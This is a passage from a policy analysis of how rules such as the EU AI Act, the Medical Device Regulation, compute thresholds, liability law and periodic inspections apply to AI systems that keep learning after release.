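Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles an FDA plan, but as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A description as broad as "the model will adapt to local patients" would cover almost anything the model might do.

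If a system continues to learn, Article 15(4) of the Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. They must also take suitable countermeasures against any feedback loops that remain. A hospital model could create such a loop if it learned from records of patients whom its alerts had helped. The Act doesn't ban this kind of learning, but it treats the feedback as a danger to control, not only as a difficulty for assessors.

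As adopted in 2024, the Act set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for systems in listed sensitive uses, and in August 2027 for those in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

Medical devices must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, this regulation has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning after release. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change control plans like those in the United States. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* finds that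 Chinese and Japanese regulators also prefer locked algorithms, and attributes this to the certainty locking provides.

### Compute thresholds and models that learn in use

Rules for the most capable general-purpose models often depend on training compute, the number of operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts the developer's later fine-tuning. Legislators use compute because they can specify it in advance and because it roughly tracks capability.

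Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that it would become a less reliable guide if models gained abilities in use. Some arithmetic shows why. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, so a model with 100 billion weights that learned from a billion tokens of one company's work would need about

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations

This is 0.006% of the EU threshold. If the company were a drug developer, the model might learn something dangerous about biology while its official compute hardly changed.

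Learning from many customers at once could take much more computation. If the same model learned from five billion tokens every five hours, it would use about 5 × 10^24 operations in a year, half the EU threshold. A rule that counted all these operations might eventually cover a model that started below the threshold, but by then the model's behaviour could have been changing for months.

Rules that require tests or audits before release have a related weakness, because they depend on users getting the model that evaluators tested. Wilf-Townsend adds that if each customer's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. Regulators could respond by examining individual copies, monitoring them continuously, or limiting how developers let models change. Monitoring every copy could seriously intrude on users' privacy.

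In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reach a similar conclusion from a broader argument. They argue that rules focused on the model already miss improvements from better tools or more computing time per answer, and that continual learning would widen this gap because a model could become unsafe after release. They want developers to keep testing models after release, and regulators to pay more attention to companies and to the systems built on top of models.

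Regulating the company has an advantage when the company controls the learning. Cursor, for example, runs Composer's whole update cycle, so a regulator could inspect every step. But Wilf-Townsend warns that this approach would also be less effective if important changes happened after release, outside the developer's control. It would work badly for a model that learned on a customer's own computer.

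### Who is liable for what a system learned

Continued learning also makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer, who knows the most about such problems, no longer controls the model.

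In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) list continuous learning among the features that make AI systems "inherently risky", along with opacity, unpredictability and a reliance on correlations instead of causes. Their main concern is that these features make it hard for victims to prove what went wrong. Traditional EU product liability requires a defect that was present when the product went on sale, and a victim may struggle to show this if the system has since changed itself.

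A new EU directive requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The rule applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It gives manufacturers a reason to limit what their systems can learn, even where no regulator has to approve each update.

### Regular inspections

Dwarkesh Patel proposes replacing the single check before release with risk inspections every month or quarter. He argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that the moment between training and release will stop being meaningful once models learn mainly from use.

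Regular inspections would suit a changing model better than one early test. But a model that updated every five hours would go through about 146 versions between monthly inspections and 438 between quarterly ones. Inspectors could find a fault that lasted until the next inspection, but they would miss one that appeared and disappeared between inspections.

The inspection interval also affects how long a persistent fault would last. If faults appear at random and only inspectors find them, they go unnoticed for an average of half a month with monthly inspections and a month and a half with quarterly ones. With the invented numbers used earlier to compare update policies, monthly inspections would make self-updating about as safe as quarterly gated updates (3.6 point-months of harm a year against 3.8). Quarterly inspections would leave self-updating twice as harmful (8.4 against 4.2), though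 still better than never updating (14.4). Inspectors would therefore need help from automatic monitoring and users' complaints, especially for models that update often.

Patel also thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what AI will be like in a year, let alone in ten. The FDA's work on change control plans gives him some support, since more than five years passed between its first proposal and its final guidance. A rule for frontier models that took as long could be out of date by the time it was issued.

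But the same delay is a reason to start early. Goemans and colleagues argue that waiting until current rules have clearly failed could leave governments with nothing ready to replace them. How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it specifies. A fixed compute threshold could become outdated within a few years, while a duty to retest a model after it changes would suit many kinds of learning. Patel's proposal is of this second kind, so his objection does little to weaken it.

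### What the exclusions are evidence of

The reasons regulators give are mostly about assurance. The FDA was concerned that a device might respond differently from the version it had cleared, and the FAA was concerned that it couldn't qualify every version of a changing system. Type approval depends on cars matching the type that an authority approved. These would be problems even if learning made every system safer. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is the main exception because it addresses harmful feedback, but it requires developers to reduce that hazard and doesn't exclude systems that learn.

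The lack of an approval route can't be the whole explanation either. The FDA has been willing to consider automatic updates since at least 2024, yet published accounts don't identify a continuously learning device that it has authorized. Manufacturers may not want the cost or legal risk, or they may be unable to show that automatic updates will stay safe. That inability could be due to the limits of current testing methods, but we'd also expect it if the updates were unsafe.

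The available incident records can't establish whether learning devices are less safe than locked ones, though such records could in principle. A later review by Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found 943 reports involving 823 AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database between 2010 and 2023. If nearly all of those devices were locked, the reports show that locked devices can be involved in harm, but they provide no group of learning devices for comparison. Even harm from locked devices is hard to measure from these reports, because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event. If a sepsis model missed slightly more patients every month, the database might contain no sign of it.

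The same gap would affect learning devices if regulators began to approve them. A sudden failure after a bad update would probably lead to a report, while a slow decline in a locked device would not, so learning devices could look worse than they were. But regulators would probably approve the simplest and most tightly limited learning devices first, which would make learning look safer than it is in general. A fair comparison would need regular measurements of accuracy and harm from both kinds of device in similar hospitals over the same period.
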